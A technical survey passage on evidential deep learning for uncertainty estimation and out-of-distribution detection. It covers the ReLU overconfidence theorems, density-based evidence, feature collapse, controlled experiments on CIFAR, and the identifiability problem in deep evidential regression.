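An evidential network's output on inputs that the training distribution cannot produce depends on its architecture and the weights it happened to learn. Several proofs describe this output for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) when the input is far enough from the data.

### Piecewise linear networks

Each ReLU is either off, with an output of zero, or on, passing its input through unchanged. For all inputs that turn on the same units, the network computes a single affine function, Vx + a, with a fixed matrix V and vector a. There are finitely many on-off patterns, so the network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and computes one affine function in each.

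Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out the consequence for ordinary classifiers. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor δ moves it outwards along a straight ray. The ray cannot leave a convex region and later return to it, so it must eventually stay in one region. From then on, every logit changes linearly with δ. The gap between the logit with the largest slope and the others keeps widening, so its softmax probability approaches 1. With two classes and a gap that grows by 0.02 per unit of δ, the probability is 0.73 at δ = 50 and 0.99995 at δ = 500.

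The theorem holds for almost every direction if no two classes have identical rows in V. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only means that the network reaches the same confidence further from the data. Hein and colleagues also proved that classifiers built from radial basis functions, which respond only near fixed centres, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data, so the problem comes from the ReLU architecture rather than from classification itself.

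Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the argument from confidence to uncertainty scores and from one network to several. They let a single feature grow while the others stay fixed, as when one measurement of a patient becomes extreme. Their main theorem covers four scores:

- the maximum softmax probability;
- the variance of the class probabilities across networks, averaged over the classes;
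- the entropy of the mean prediction;
- the mutual information between the prediction and the network's weights.

By the theorem, the score converges to a fixed value whether the networks are members of an ensemble or repeated passes with dropout. The stronger result, that confidence approaches 1, is a separate proposition about a single network and requires that no two logits have the same slope in the growing feature.

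Convergence along the ray requires almost no conditions, because the softmax of several linear functions of δ always converges as δ grows, and so does any continuous function of the members' probabilities. The theorem's condition that V has no zero entries is meant to support a stronger claim, that the score's gradient vanishes and leaves wide flat areas of constant uncertainty. The condition is slightly too weak for that claim, because if two classes tie for the steepest slope, their relative probabilities can still depend on the other features.

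Far from the training data, an ensemble's mutual information can settle at a high or a low value. Suppose that two members each become certain of a class there. If they choose different classes, the mutual information settles at 0.69 nats, the maximum for two members, and the ensemble detects the input. If they choose the same class, it settles at zero and the ensemble does not detect the input, even if the members' logits differ greatly. For example, one member may favour the class by a logit margin of 50 and the other by 500, but both probabilities are almost exactly 1. Toure and Stephens (2026) prove in *Not Just How Much, But Where* that the variance of a class probability with mean μ is at most μ(1 − μ), which is close to zero when μ is close to 1.

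Ulmer and Cinà illustrated their theorem with a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons. A single network, dropout and a plain ensemble all had large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. These areas were less apparent in an ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ. Ulmer and Cinà concluded that such methods cannot reliably detect OOD inputs, but the theorem alone does not prove this for ensembles, because it does not establish how high the fixed score is.

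### Growth of evidence along a ray

None of the four scores is vacuity, and Ulmer and Cinà mention Dirichlet networks only as future work. The geometry still applies if the network ends in ReLU outputs, as in standard EDL. Far enough along a ray, the evidence for class k is max(0, r_k δ + c_k) for some slope r_k and constant c_k. If any slope is positive, the total evidence grows without limit and vacuity falls roughly in proportion to 1/δ.

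The following two-class network is an illustration with weights chosen by hand. It has one input x and evidence

e_1 = max(0, 2x) and e_2 = max(0, 1 − x).

At x = 5 the evidence is (10, 0), so S = 12 and vacuity is 2/12, or 0.17. At x = 500 the evidence is (1,000, 0), so S = 1,002 and vacuity is 0.002. Mutual information falls too, from 0.035 to 0.0004 nats. Vacuity is highest at x = 0, where it is 0.67. If the training inputs lie between −5 and 5, this peak is in the middle of the training range, and any threshold that flags x = 500 would also flag every training input.

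If every slope is negative along some ray, the evidence falls to zero instead of growing, and vacuity rises to 1, as a user would want. However, zero-evidence regions cause difficulties in training. The outcome depends on learned weights that the loss constrains only through the training inputs. According to *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, the squared-error term encourages the network to inflate its features and weights to raise the evidence for the correct class. Larger weights can also make the slopes outside the data steeper.

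The output function also affects how fast the evidence grows along a ray. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, grows at the same rate as ReLU for large inputs. The benchmark software by Hofman and colleagues instead sets the evidence to the exponential of the network's output, so the evidence grows exponentially. With outputs of 2x and 1 − x, the vacuity at x = 5 is 0.00009 with the exponential and 0.17 with ReLU.

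*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) is more favourable, and describes high uncertainty away from the training data as an intended effect of the Dirichlet prior and the KL penalty. The prior does make a flat distribution the default when there is no evidence, but at x = 500 in the illustration it contributes only 2 to an S of 1,002. The penalty applies only to training examples, so it can affect distant inputs only through the weights.

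### Evidence from feature density

Charpentier and colleagues designed PostNet partly in response to this problem. They objected that a Prior Network's evidence, added up over all possible inputs, has no upper limit and can far exceed the number of training examples. PostNet instead fixes the total evidence for each class at the number of training examples in that class and spreads it over the feature space.

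Charpentier and colleagues proved that in the simplified version, NatPN, evidence approaches zero along almost every ray. The proof, like that of the overconfidence theorem, uses the fact that a ReLU network eventually becomes affine along a ray. NatPN's encoder is such a network, so its features eventually move away from their starting point in a straight line. A density with bounded derivatives must approach zero along that line, because every peak of a given height has a minimum width, and infinitely many such peaks would have a total probability greater than 1. The same linear growth that makes a softmax confident therefore moves NatPN's features into regions of low density. The theorem also requires the rows of the encoder's matrix to be linearly independent.

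In an extended version of the illustration, each class has 50 training examples, the feature is x itself, and the class densities are normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred on 3 and −3.

| Input x | Vacuity, ReLU evidence | Vacuity, exponential evidence | Vacuity, density evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.00009 | 0.43 |
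| 500 | 0.002 | 0 (to any practical precision) | 1.00 |

Only the density version becomes less certain as x moves away from the class centre at 3. It is also uncertain at x = 0, since few training examples lie between the two clusters.

The theorem covers only inputs multiplied by an ever larger factor. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a model that predicts the responses of single cells, cites the theorem as proof that its evidence approaches zero under OOD conditions. But an unfamiliar cell whose measurements all lie in the usual range is also OOD, and the theorem does not cover it.

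### Feature collapse and misleading densities

Density-based evidence is computed from the encoder's features, so if the encoder maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as a training input, both receive the same evidence, however accurate the density model is. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied this failure, known as feature collapse, in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. In their two-dimensional example, the training data form two round clusters, and a marked point lies well away from both. An unconstrained network maps the whole plane onto a line and places the marked point on top of one class.

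Deep kernel learning feeds a network's features into a Gaussian process, a model that defines a probability distribution over functions. Its loss contains a data-fit term and a complexity penalty, which is the logarithm of the determinant of the matrix of similarities between training inputs. Near the end of training, the data-fit term is almost constant, so the network can lower the loss mainly by reducing the penalty. The determinant shrinks when features lie close together, which encourages the network to discard differences between inputs.

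PostNet has a different loss, but it may create a similar incentive. Its entropy term has a weight of 0.00001, so the formula for the shared target in the previous section gives an ideal evidence of 100,000 at every training input. With 50,000 training examples, this requires a feature density of 2 at every training input. Because the density integrates to 1, the encoder would have to map the training inputs into a region with a volume of at most one half. Unfamiliar inputs need not map to the same region, but the loss doesn't prevent it.

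The remedy of van Amersfoort and colleagues is to make the encoder approximately preserve distances. For some positive constants c and C, any two inputs should satisfy

c‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ C‖x − x′‖.

The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large jumps in the features. With CIFAR-10 as familiar data and SVHN as unfamiliar data, one deep kernel method had an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it. A second method improved from 0.876 to 0.958. Classification accuracy was above 93% in every case, including the one where detection was at chance. The constrained and unconstrained networks also had different architectures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint.

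An encoder with fewer features than inputs cannot satisfy the lower bound everywhere. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a continuous map to a smaller number of features must send some different images to the same point. An encoder with more features has to discard less information, so van Amersfoort and colleagues did not reduce the features to 25, as an earlier method had. PostNet, however, relies on density estimation, which is harder in many dimensions, and its designers found that too many features lowered performance.

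The density model can fail even when the features remain distinct. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) reports that a normalizing flow trained on pictures of clothing gives higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. The paper found that such flows learn local pixel correlations and generic image transformations rather than what distinguishes the training images.

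An input can also have high density and be unlike the training data when the density model is exactly right. In a standard normal distribution with 1,000 dimensions, the density at the origin is about e^500 times higher than at a typical sample, yet nearly all samples lie about 32 units away. With six dimensions the ratio is only about 20, which supports PostNet's choice to model a few features instead of thousands of pixels. The finding of Kirichenko and colleagues concerns pixels, so it shows that density models can assign high density to unfamiliar inputs, but not how often PostNet's does.

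A more recent proposal keeps the density but separates it from the classifier. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, first prove a finite-sample version of the shared target, in which a network that fits the training set perfectly again gives every training input the same total evidence, ν. They then replace this constant and set the evidence to

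e_k = n · p(x) · P(k | x),

where n is the number of training examples, p(x) comes from a density model and P(k | x) from a separately trained classifier. Removing the density left detection close to chance in their tests.

By Bayes' rule, this formula equals PostNet's if both use exact densities in the same space. In practice, the method differs from PostNet by training the density and the encoder separately. On CIFAR-10, Carlotti and colleagues fitted the density to 640 features from a trained classifier, so feature collapse remains possible.

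Carlotti and colleagues also prove that, for familiar inputs, if both estimates converge to the truth, the distribution predicted with this new evidence converges to the true class probabilities as n grows. For an unfamiliar input with a true density of zero, a converging density estimate could shrink in proportion to 1/√n, and the evidence would then grow in proportion to √n. To guarantee detection, the estimated density would need to shrink faster than 1/n.

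### Exact Bayesian inference

Bengs and colleagues concluded that learning about epistemic uncertainty requires a Bayesian method with a prior. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that even exact Bayesian inference does not guarantee out-of-distribution detection. In their example, a learner considers only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. Once the data show that g is correct, the learner is certain everywhere, including at inputs unlike any in the training data. Uncertainty stays high away from the data only if the prior includes many functions that agree on the training inputs and disagree elsewhere.

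A neural network's architecture and the prior on its weights together determine its prior over functions. To study this without approximation errors, D'Angelo and Henning used the fact that a very wide Bayesian network becomes a Gaussian process, for which exact regression is possible. The variance of the predicted function at a new input x* has the form

k(x*, x*) − Σ β_i(x*) k(x*, x_i),

where the kernel k measures how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related, the x_i are the training inputs, and the weights β_i depend on the data and on x*. With a radial basis function kernel, the first term is constant and the second fades with distance from the data. Uncertainty therefore returns to its prior level away from the training inputs, much like a constant minus an estimate of their density.

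The prior variance of a wide ReLU network's kernel varies with the input, and the kernel's values do not correspond to distance. On a small two-dimensional dataset, its uncertainty followed the data less well than that of the radial basis function kernel. Networks of moderate width behaved similarly under a slower, sampling-based form of inference. In a test with images of two digits, the least uncertain clothing image had much lower uncertainty than the most uncertain test digit. This comparison uses only the extremes of each set, so it shows that the scores overlap but not by how much.

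A prior that improves OOD detection may make predictions less accurate. On data with a repeating pattern, D'Angelo and Henning found that a periodic kernel had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for a radial basis function kernel, but the periodic kernel's uncertainty did not rise outside the training data. That confidence is justified if the pattern continues, although the inputs are still OOD.

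These experiments mostly use low-dimensional regression problems, and D'Angelo and Henning warn that the resemblance to density estimation probably does not hold for high-dimensional inputs. The two-function argument does not depend on dimension. It shows that exact Bayesian uncertainty need not be high on OOD inputs, although a particular prior could still work well.

### Bounded images

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because valid pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so cannot be scaled up indefinitely. To find how far out the effect begins, they multiplied the pixel values of random noise images by increasing factors until an ordinary classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then clipped the scaled-up noise for CIFAR-10 to the valid range,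 which set most pixels to their maximum. The classifier still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of these images.

High confidence is therefore possible within the valid range, but the same CIFAR-10 classifier was less confident on unfamiliar natural images, the opposite of the behaviour far along a ray. Its average confidence was 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.800 on SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.850. An image within the pixel range may lie in any of a huge number of small linear regions, and these theorems do not determine how the network ranks inputs there, so they do not predict failure on a photograph of a new class or explain success.

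Training can also move the overconfident inputs further from anything a camera would produce, although the theorem still applies to the resulting network. Hein and colleagues trained a second CIFAR-10 classifier to give low confidence on noise and on the nearby images that drew the highest confidence. This raised the median factor from 8.1 to 45.3 and reduced the share of overconfident valid images from 99.9% to 3.4%.

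The limit is more relevant to inputs without natural bounds, such as medical measurements, and to preprocessing errors. Charpentier and colleagues simulated a preprocessing error by leaving SVHN pixels unscaled. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, two Prior Networks scored 0.191 and 0.248 in AUC-PR, dropout scored 0.537, and PostNet scored 0.993. A simple check of the input range would catch this error without an uncertainty estimate.

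The proofs also don't cover some common types of data and architecture. Ulmer and Cinà note that a categorical feature cannot grow without limit, and they leave open whether their results extend to GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU that many language models use. Transformers also use layer normalization, which divides each vector of activations by its own spread. This operation is not piecewise linear, and it can cancel the growth that all these arguments depend on.

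## Controlled experiments on why evidential networks separate inputs, or fail to

The proofs do not establish how a trained network ranks ordinary photographs. To study this, researchers have trained versions of a network that differ in one respect, such as the size of the training set, the loss or the use of OOD examples. The main experiments date from 2020 to 2024, and later work has confirmed some of their explanations and qualified others.

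### Training set size and the penalty weight

Shen and colleagues predicted from their formula for the shared target that the spread on familiar inputs does not depend on the amount of data. To test this, they trained Belief Matching, the reversed Prior Network, PostNet and NatPN on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, then measured accuracy and average mutual information on held-out test images. Accuracy rose as the training set grew, but mutual information stayed almost constant for all four methods. The same happened on a small artificial dataset.

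For comparison, Jain and Bates (2025) proved in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* that a Bayesian model's mutual information shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n training examples, if the model can represent the true probabilities and meets some regularity conditions. Ten times as much data should therefore reduce it by about 90%. Neural networks do not strictly meet these conditions, but a nearly flat curve is far from the predicted tenfold fall.

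In a second experiment, Shen and colleagues changed only the penalty's weight, λ. The networks' estimates of aleatoric uncertainty changed with it, although the randomness in CIFAR-10's labels stayed the same. This change also follows from the methods' shared target distribution. An image that certainly belongs to one of ten classes has no aleatoric uncertainty, but the target implies 1.49 nats of it at λ = 0.1 and 0.07 nats at λ = 0.001. Users of these four methods therefore cannot interpret the epistemic estimate as the benefit of collecting more data and the aleatoric estimate as the noise in the labels.

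*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on CIFAR-100 with standard EDL, which the formula does not cover. EDL's epistemic uncertainty rose at some points as the training set grew, and its accuracy dropped at 5,000 images. The paper also tested its own method, derived from possibility theory (an alternative to probability theory), and found that its uncertainty fell steadily. However, this method's loss also depends only on the Dirichlet parameters and a single label, so its ideal output cannot depend on sample size either. The fall must come from how the network fits a finite training set, so a falling curve does not prove that the loss rewards accurate uncertainty.

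*SEVI* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning system that uses evidential uncertainty to decide when a robot needs to recover from a likely failure. Its developers trained separate networks on three different amounts of data from one region of failures, and tested them all on the same 50 held-out failure trajectories from that region. Uncertainty also fell consistently here as coverage increased. This experiment varied the coverage of one region, whereas the CIFAR-10 experiment varied the size of a sample from the whole distribution. The two results can both be right, because a network with little data from a region may treat it as almost OOD.

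The fault may extend beyond evidential networks. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reports that common models and calibration techniques violate basic principles of epistemic uncertainty, including one about the amount of data. It attributes this to poor approximations of the Bayesian posterior. In the paper's tests, a new regularizer for deep ensembles restored the expected behaviour.

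### Changing the loss

All of these measurements used familiar inputs or a single known region. To test how λ affects OOD detection, Shen and colleagues trained the four methods on CIFAR-10 with λ between 0.1 and 0.0001. They averaged AUROC over four OOD sets: SVHN, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), Tiny ImageNet and artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Smaller values of λ generally gave better detection.

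At λ = 0.0001, the ideal evidence for every familiar image is 10,000, as if a quarter of the 40,000 training images were relevant to each one. This value makes sense if the network is an energy-based detector, as Shen and colleagues propose, but it is hard to defend as a count of observations. Users of such detectors set target energies for familiar and unfamiliar inputs by hand, and λ plays a similar role. With ten classes, the ideal energy for a familiar image is −3.0 at λ = 0.1 and −9.2 at λ = 0.0001, compared with −2.3 for an input with no evidence. A smaller λ widens the intended gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, although only the Prior Network's loss enforces that gap.

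They also tested whether the statistical derivation of the loss matters. In place of the KL divergence, they trained the networks to minimise

Σ [ln α_k − ln(1 + νy_k)]²,

where ν = 1/λ and y is the label vector. This loss pushes the Dirichlet parameters towards nearly the same values, but has no Bayesian justification. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, detection of OOD inputs and of ambiguous inputs remained comparable. The KL divergence is therefore not needed for the separation. Because the two losses have nearly the same target, the experiment cannot show whether the target itself is needed.

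The same replacement was also tested on artificial data, with 1,000 training points from three round clusters in a plane. With either loss, Belief Matching could not distinguish the region around the clusters from the empty plane, while the methods with density estimates or OOD training examples could. The density estimates and OOD examples appeared to make detection work on this data, but they gave no clear advantage on images.

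### OOD examples and density estimates on images

On familiar inputs, Belief Matching has the same ideal output as the reversed Prior Network, PostNet and NatPN, but it uses neither OOD examples nor density estimates, so it can serve as a baseline for methods that add either one. Shen and colleagues used the same base network for every method on a given dataset and averaged five runs. The table gives the mean AUROC over the four OOD sets, with the corrupted images taken from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as appropriate. MI is mutual information and DE is differential entropy.

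| Method | CIFAR-10, MI | CIFAR-10, DE | CIFAR-100, MI | CIFAR-100, DE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief Matching | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Standard EDL | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Reversed Prior Network | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| PostNet | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| NatPN | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Dropout distillation | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Ensemble distillation | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
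| Bootstrap distillation | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The Prior Network did worse than the baseline on CIFAR-10 even though it was the only method to train on OOD examples. On CIFAR-100, its OOD training examples came from Tiny ImageNet, yet its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet test images was only 0.62 using mutual information as the score. Because the training and test images came from the same collection, unrepresentative OOD examples cannot explain this result. In theory, the loss should drive the evidence on such images to zero, so the trained network was evidently far from the ideal minimum.

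Shen and colleagues traced part of the problem to batch normalization, which rescales a network's activations by their mean and variance within each training batch. They trained the Prior Network on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 architectures, each with and without batch normalization layers. Removing the layers improved detection, which may explain why earlier papers reported such different results for Prior Networks. Mixing familiar and OOD images during training may distort the stored averages that the layers use at test time, but they did not test this explanation. The training loss also fluctuated so much that they chose the final network by its validation accuracy, which does not measure detection.

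To examine density estimates, Shen and colleagues trained a PostNet with only two features so that they could plot them. The density model correctly gave low uncertainty where training features were common and high uncertainty elsewhere. But the encoder showed feature collapse, placing images from all four OOD sets in the same region as CIFAR-10 images. They also suggest that density models struggle at moderate dimensionality, but an experiment with two features cannot test that. Compressing an image into two numbers also makes collapse more likely, and the PostNet in the CIFAR-10 comparison, which had six features, detected OOD inputs fairly well.

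NatPN's result depends strongly on the score. One score gave an AUROC of 0.20, which means it rated a random OOD image as more certain than a random familiar one about 80% of the time. Differential entropy ranked the same images somewhat better than chance. NatPN's designers reported better detection on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so the poor result here may be due as much to the implementation as to the method itself.

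### Distillation from many networks

Shen and colleagues blame these problems on using a single trained network, which leaves out uncertainty about its weights. Their alternative, bootstrap distillation, takes the uncertainty from many networks and compresses it into one. They trained 100 ordinary classifiers, each on a random 80% of the training images, which gave 100 vectors of class probabilities for every training image. A final network then learned to output a Dirichlet distribution under which those vectors were likely. They softened the probabilities at the start of this final training and gradually removed the softening.

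With this method, unlike the others, mutual information fell steadily as the training set grew. Detection improved little on CIFAR-10, where Belief Matching already scored 0.94. On CIFAR-100, the method scored 0.81 with differential entropy, compared with 0.70 for the best methods without distillation. The distilled network was also a more accurate classifier, which may account for some of the gain. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 65.4%, compared with 54.3% for Belief Matching and 62.9% for standard EDL.

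This performance required training 100 networks before the final one, although prediction still took a single pass. Using as few as five networks reduced the training compute but worsened detection, especially on CIFAR-100. Evidential networks had attracted users because they took little compute to train, an advantage this method therefore lost.

Two older distillation methods serve as controls. Dropout distillation, which takes its 100 predictions from a single network with dropout, did worse than Belief Matching on both datasets, so distillation alone is not enough and the source of the disagreement matters. Ensemble distillation, which uses 100 networks trained with different random seeds instead of different subsets, did about as well as the bootstrap version. On CIFAR-100 with mutual information, ensemble distillation led by 0.76 to 0.73 over all four test sets, but bootstrap distillation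 led by 0.80 to 0.78 without the corrupted images, which would not count as OOD in many benchmarks.

Jain and Bates offer a likely reason for the near tie. They trained 25 networks with different seeds on each of 25 randomly reweighted versions of CIFAR-10, and split the mutual information into a part due to the data and a part due to the seeds. The part due to the data was 11% as large as the part due to the seeds on CIFAR-10, 30% on ImageNet, and 66% on a set of 900 images of skin lesions. Resampling therefore adds little on CIFAR-10 if the networks already differ in their seeds, and bootstrap distillation probably works more because it trains many networks than because it varies their data.

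Distillation still leaves the output on OOD inputs unconstrained, because the distilled network learns only from the original networks' predictions on training images. The original networks may disagree about an unfamiliar photograph, but the distilled network has to reproduce that disagreement without having been trained on an example of it.

### Evidence and misclassification

At the ideal minimum of its loss, standard EDL assigns high vacuity to ambiguous but familiar inputs. Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) found a matching pattern in trained networks in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*. They attribute it to the penalty on evidence for wrong classes, which suppresses evidence near class boundaries, where mistakes are common. If so, a network should assign higher vacuity to inputs from classes it often gets wrong, even after training on thousands of examples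 of those classes.

Davies and colleagues trained 90 small convolutional networks on MNIST, with different random seeds and different schedules for introducing the penalty. For each digit, they compared recall (the share of its images classified correctly) with uncertainty. The correlation was −0.9975, almost perfectly linear. The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.85, so a few digits with very poor recall may have strongly influenced the first figure. They use "uncertainty" and "Dirichlet strength" (the sum S) interchangeably for the plotted quantity, although the two move in opposite directions. The negative correlation fits their explanation only if the quantity is uncertainty.

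The same test gave correlations between −0.40 and −0.49 for two methods that train with OOD samples, a Prior Network and EDL-GEN. EDL-GEN makes its own OOD samples by adding noise to a compressed representation of the training images.

Davies and colleagues also tested how accurately simple classifiers could predict the class from S alone. On IMDB film reviews, which a BERT language model had learned to label as positive or negative, the best classifier was 94.3% accurate, compared with 94.0% for the language model itself. On 20 newsgroup topics, the corresponding accuracies were 76.2% and 80.1%. On MNIST, the best classifier was only 37.9% accurate, though chance is about 10%. When S came from a Prior Network, accuracy fell to 55% on IMDB and 15% on MNIST, both close to chance.

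On IMDB, the evidence for each sentiment had collapsed to nearly a single value, so a threshold between the two values would flag almost every review of one sentiment as unfamiliar and almost none of the other. Misclassification alone does not obviously explain such a clean split, and Davies and colleagues leave for later work why the effect is stronger in text.

They attribute the difference between the methods to OOD training samples, but a Prior Network also has the same target for S in every familiar class, which should weaken the link between S and the class even without OOD samples. Separating the two explanations would require adding OOD samples to standard EDL or removing them from the Prior Network. Their version of EDL also used one of the logarithmic data terms that Sensoy and colleagues had tried and dropped, although preliminary runs with other terms gave consistent results.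 None of these tests measured OOD detection directly, but they show that high vacuity can mean an input is difficult as well as unfamiliar, and a detector cannot distinguish the two from vacuity alone.

### Small changes to the input

A detector can separate two test sets well on average and still depend on fragile features. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested standard EDL, PostNet, a Prior Network and ensemble distillation on images with small, deliberately chosen changes that left their meaning intact. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, three of the four methods started with an AUC-PR of about 0.8. Moderate changes to either the familiar or the unfamiliar images cut this to 0.35 or less. The Prior Network started lower and also declined.

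The four methods differ in their losses, their use of OOD data and their source of evidence, so none of these design choices was enough to make the separation robust. Distillation from an ensemble did not prevent the failure either. Kopetzki and colleagues tried several forms of robust training, which tended to protect either familiar or unfamiliar inputs, rarely both. Ordinary classifiers are also sensitive to such small changes, so the result applies to neural networks generally as much as to evidential ones. It describes the worst case and does not predict how often a camera or sensor would produce such an input by accident.

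### Small datasets and few architectures

Most of these experiments used images of at most 32 by 32 pixels and networks such as LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The text experiments used BERT but tested the link between evidence and class, not detection. Experiments on CIFAR-10 cannot show whether batch normalization causes the same trouble in a much larger network, or whether vision transformers trained on millions of photographs show the same feature collapse. The additions that fixed detection on the artificial three-cluster data did not help on CIFAR-10, so findings from these small experiments may not carry over to larger ones.

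Changing one factor at a time also hides interactions between factors. OOD training examples looked harmful with one architecture and more useful with another, so a conclusion drawn from only one architecture would not have held for the other. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* similarly reports that evidential training is sensitive to the architecture and the strength of the penalty.

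The choice of OOD sets also limits the conclusions. Of the four sets, only Tiny ImageNet tests detection of new classes that are near-OOD for CIFAR-10. It was also the hardest for Belief Matching on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.98 on SVHN. An average over the four sets is therefore a poor measure of near-OOD detection.

The largest gap in these explanations is why Belief Matching reached 0.98 on SVHN without OOD examples, density estimates or an ensemble. No loss examined here explains it, which leaves the learned features as the main candidate. Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, varied the training scheme, the architecture and the prior in methods that need only one forward pass. They found that the expressiveness of the core network was crucial, that training it separately from the part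 that estimates uncertainty could help considerably, and that the prior had little effect. Constraints against feature collapse sometimes worsened the trade-off between detecting OOD inputs and classifying them correctly. These results suggest that the encoder matters more than the Dirichlet output, but they do not identify which features lead a network to assign less evidence to an unfamiliar photograph.

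## Evidential regression in theory and in tests

Many networks predict a number instead of a class, such as the distance to each point in a photograph or the energy of a molecule. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2020) extended evidential learning to these tasks. Chemists and biologists have since adopted the method and compared it with ensembles, often on data that differ from the training set.

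### Four outputs for one prediction

A common probabilistic regression network predicts a normal distribution for the target, with mean μ and variance σ². Deep Evidential Regression treats μ and σ² as unknown and predicts a distribution over both, the Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution. The network has one output for each of its four parameters, γ, ν, α and β. The variance σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution set by α and β. Given σ², the mean μ follows a normal distribution centred on γ with variance σ²/ν. This leads to three formulas:

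prediction = γ, aleatoric variance = β/(α − 1), epistemic variance = β/(ν(α − 1)).

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, so ν acts as a count of observations. For example, ν = 9 stands for nine "virtual" observations of the mean, because the average of nine noisy measurements has one ninth of the variance of a single measurement.

Averaging over all possible values of μ and σ² gives a Student-t distribution for the target, which resembles a normal distribution with heavier tails. The first part of the loss is the negative logarithm of its density at the observed value y. The second part, the regulariser, is

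λ · |y − γ| · (2ν + α),

which penalises evidence in proportion to the size of the error. Standard EDL uses a KL divergence from a distribution with no evidence, but Amini and colleagues found that this divergence is undefined for the Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution.

Amini and colleagues tested evidential regression mainly on depth estimation. They trained a network on more than 27,000 images of indoor scenes such as kitchens and bedrooms from the NYU Depth v2 dataset. On new indoor images its calibration error was 0.033, compared with 0.048 for an ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. For the OOD test they used ApolloScape, a set of outdoor driving scenes, and scored each image by its average predicted entropy. The outdoor images had clearly higher entropies, and Amini and colleagues described the result as "on par with epistemic uncertainty estimation baselines". Roads differ from bedrooms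 in colour, lighting and range of depths, so this was a far-OOD test, and an unfamiliar kind of room would have been much harder to detect.

### Three quantities for four parameters

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, found a basic problem with the loss. The likelihood it uses is a Student-t distribution, which has only three parameters: its location γ, its squared scale β(1 + ν)/(να), and its degrees of freedom 2α. The data can therefore determine γ, α and the scale, but not ν and β separately, because the two can change together without affecting the likelihood.

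In the following example, α is 2 and the squared scale is 1 in every row. The last column gives the regulariser for an error of 1, before multiplication by λ.

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance | Regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |

All three rows assign the same density to every possible observation, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Yet the epistemic variance in the first row is nine times that in the last. The likelihood fixes the total variance but not ν, which determines the epistemic share, 1/(1 + ν).

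The regulariser does distinguish the rows, but not according to the data. Predictions almost never match the labels exactly, so a smaller ν gives a smaller penalty. The loss keeps falling as ν approaches zero, with β shrinking to preserve the scale. At that limit the aleatoric variance is zero and the epistemic variance is the full 2. In a network trained to the minimum, label noise would therefore appear as epistemic uncertainty, even after a million examples. The likelihood term is what Jürgens and colleagues call an inner loss, and they proved more generally that such losses leave the spread undetermined.

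### Learning speed as a proxy

The method nevertheless gives plausible results, and Meinert and colleagues studied the training process to find out why. They repeated a test from the original paper, using 1,000 points from the curve y = x³, with x between −4 and 4 and added noise with a standard deviation of 3. Across 50 networks with different starting weights, the epistemic uncertainty rose outside this range, as Amini and colleagues had reported, although the amount varied between runs.

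The regulariser pushes ν down in proportion to the current error. Where the network learns the curve slowly, errors stay large for longer and ν falls further. Meinert and colleagues found that the errors in the first few passes through the data largely determined the final ν. The reported epistemic uncertainty is therefore a proxy for how quickly the network learned each part of the curve.

This signal survives only because training stops early. The width of the Student-t distribution depends on ν, α and β together, so the optimiser first finds the right width and then drifts slowly towards ν = 0. When Meinert and colleagues added a similar regulariser to other likelihoods that did not contain ν, ν fell to zero almost immediately and the signal disappeared. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) describes another training problem, in which gradients vanish for examples with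 very high predicted uncertainty, so the network stops learning from them.

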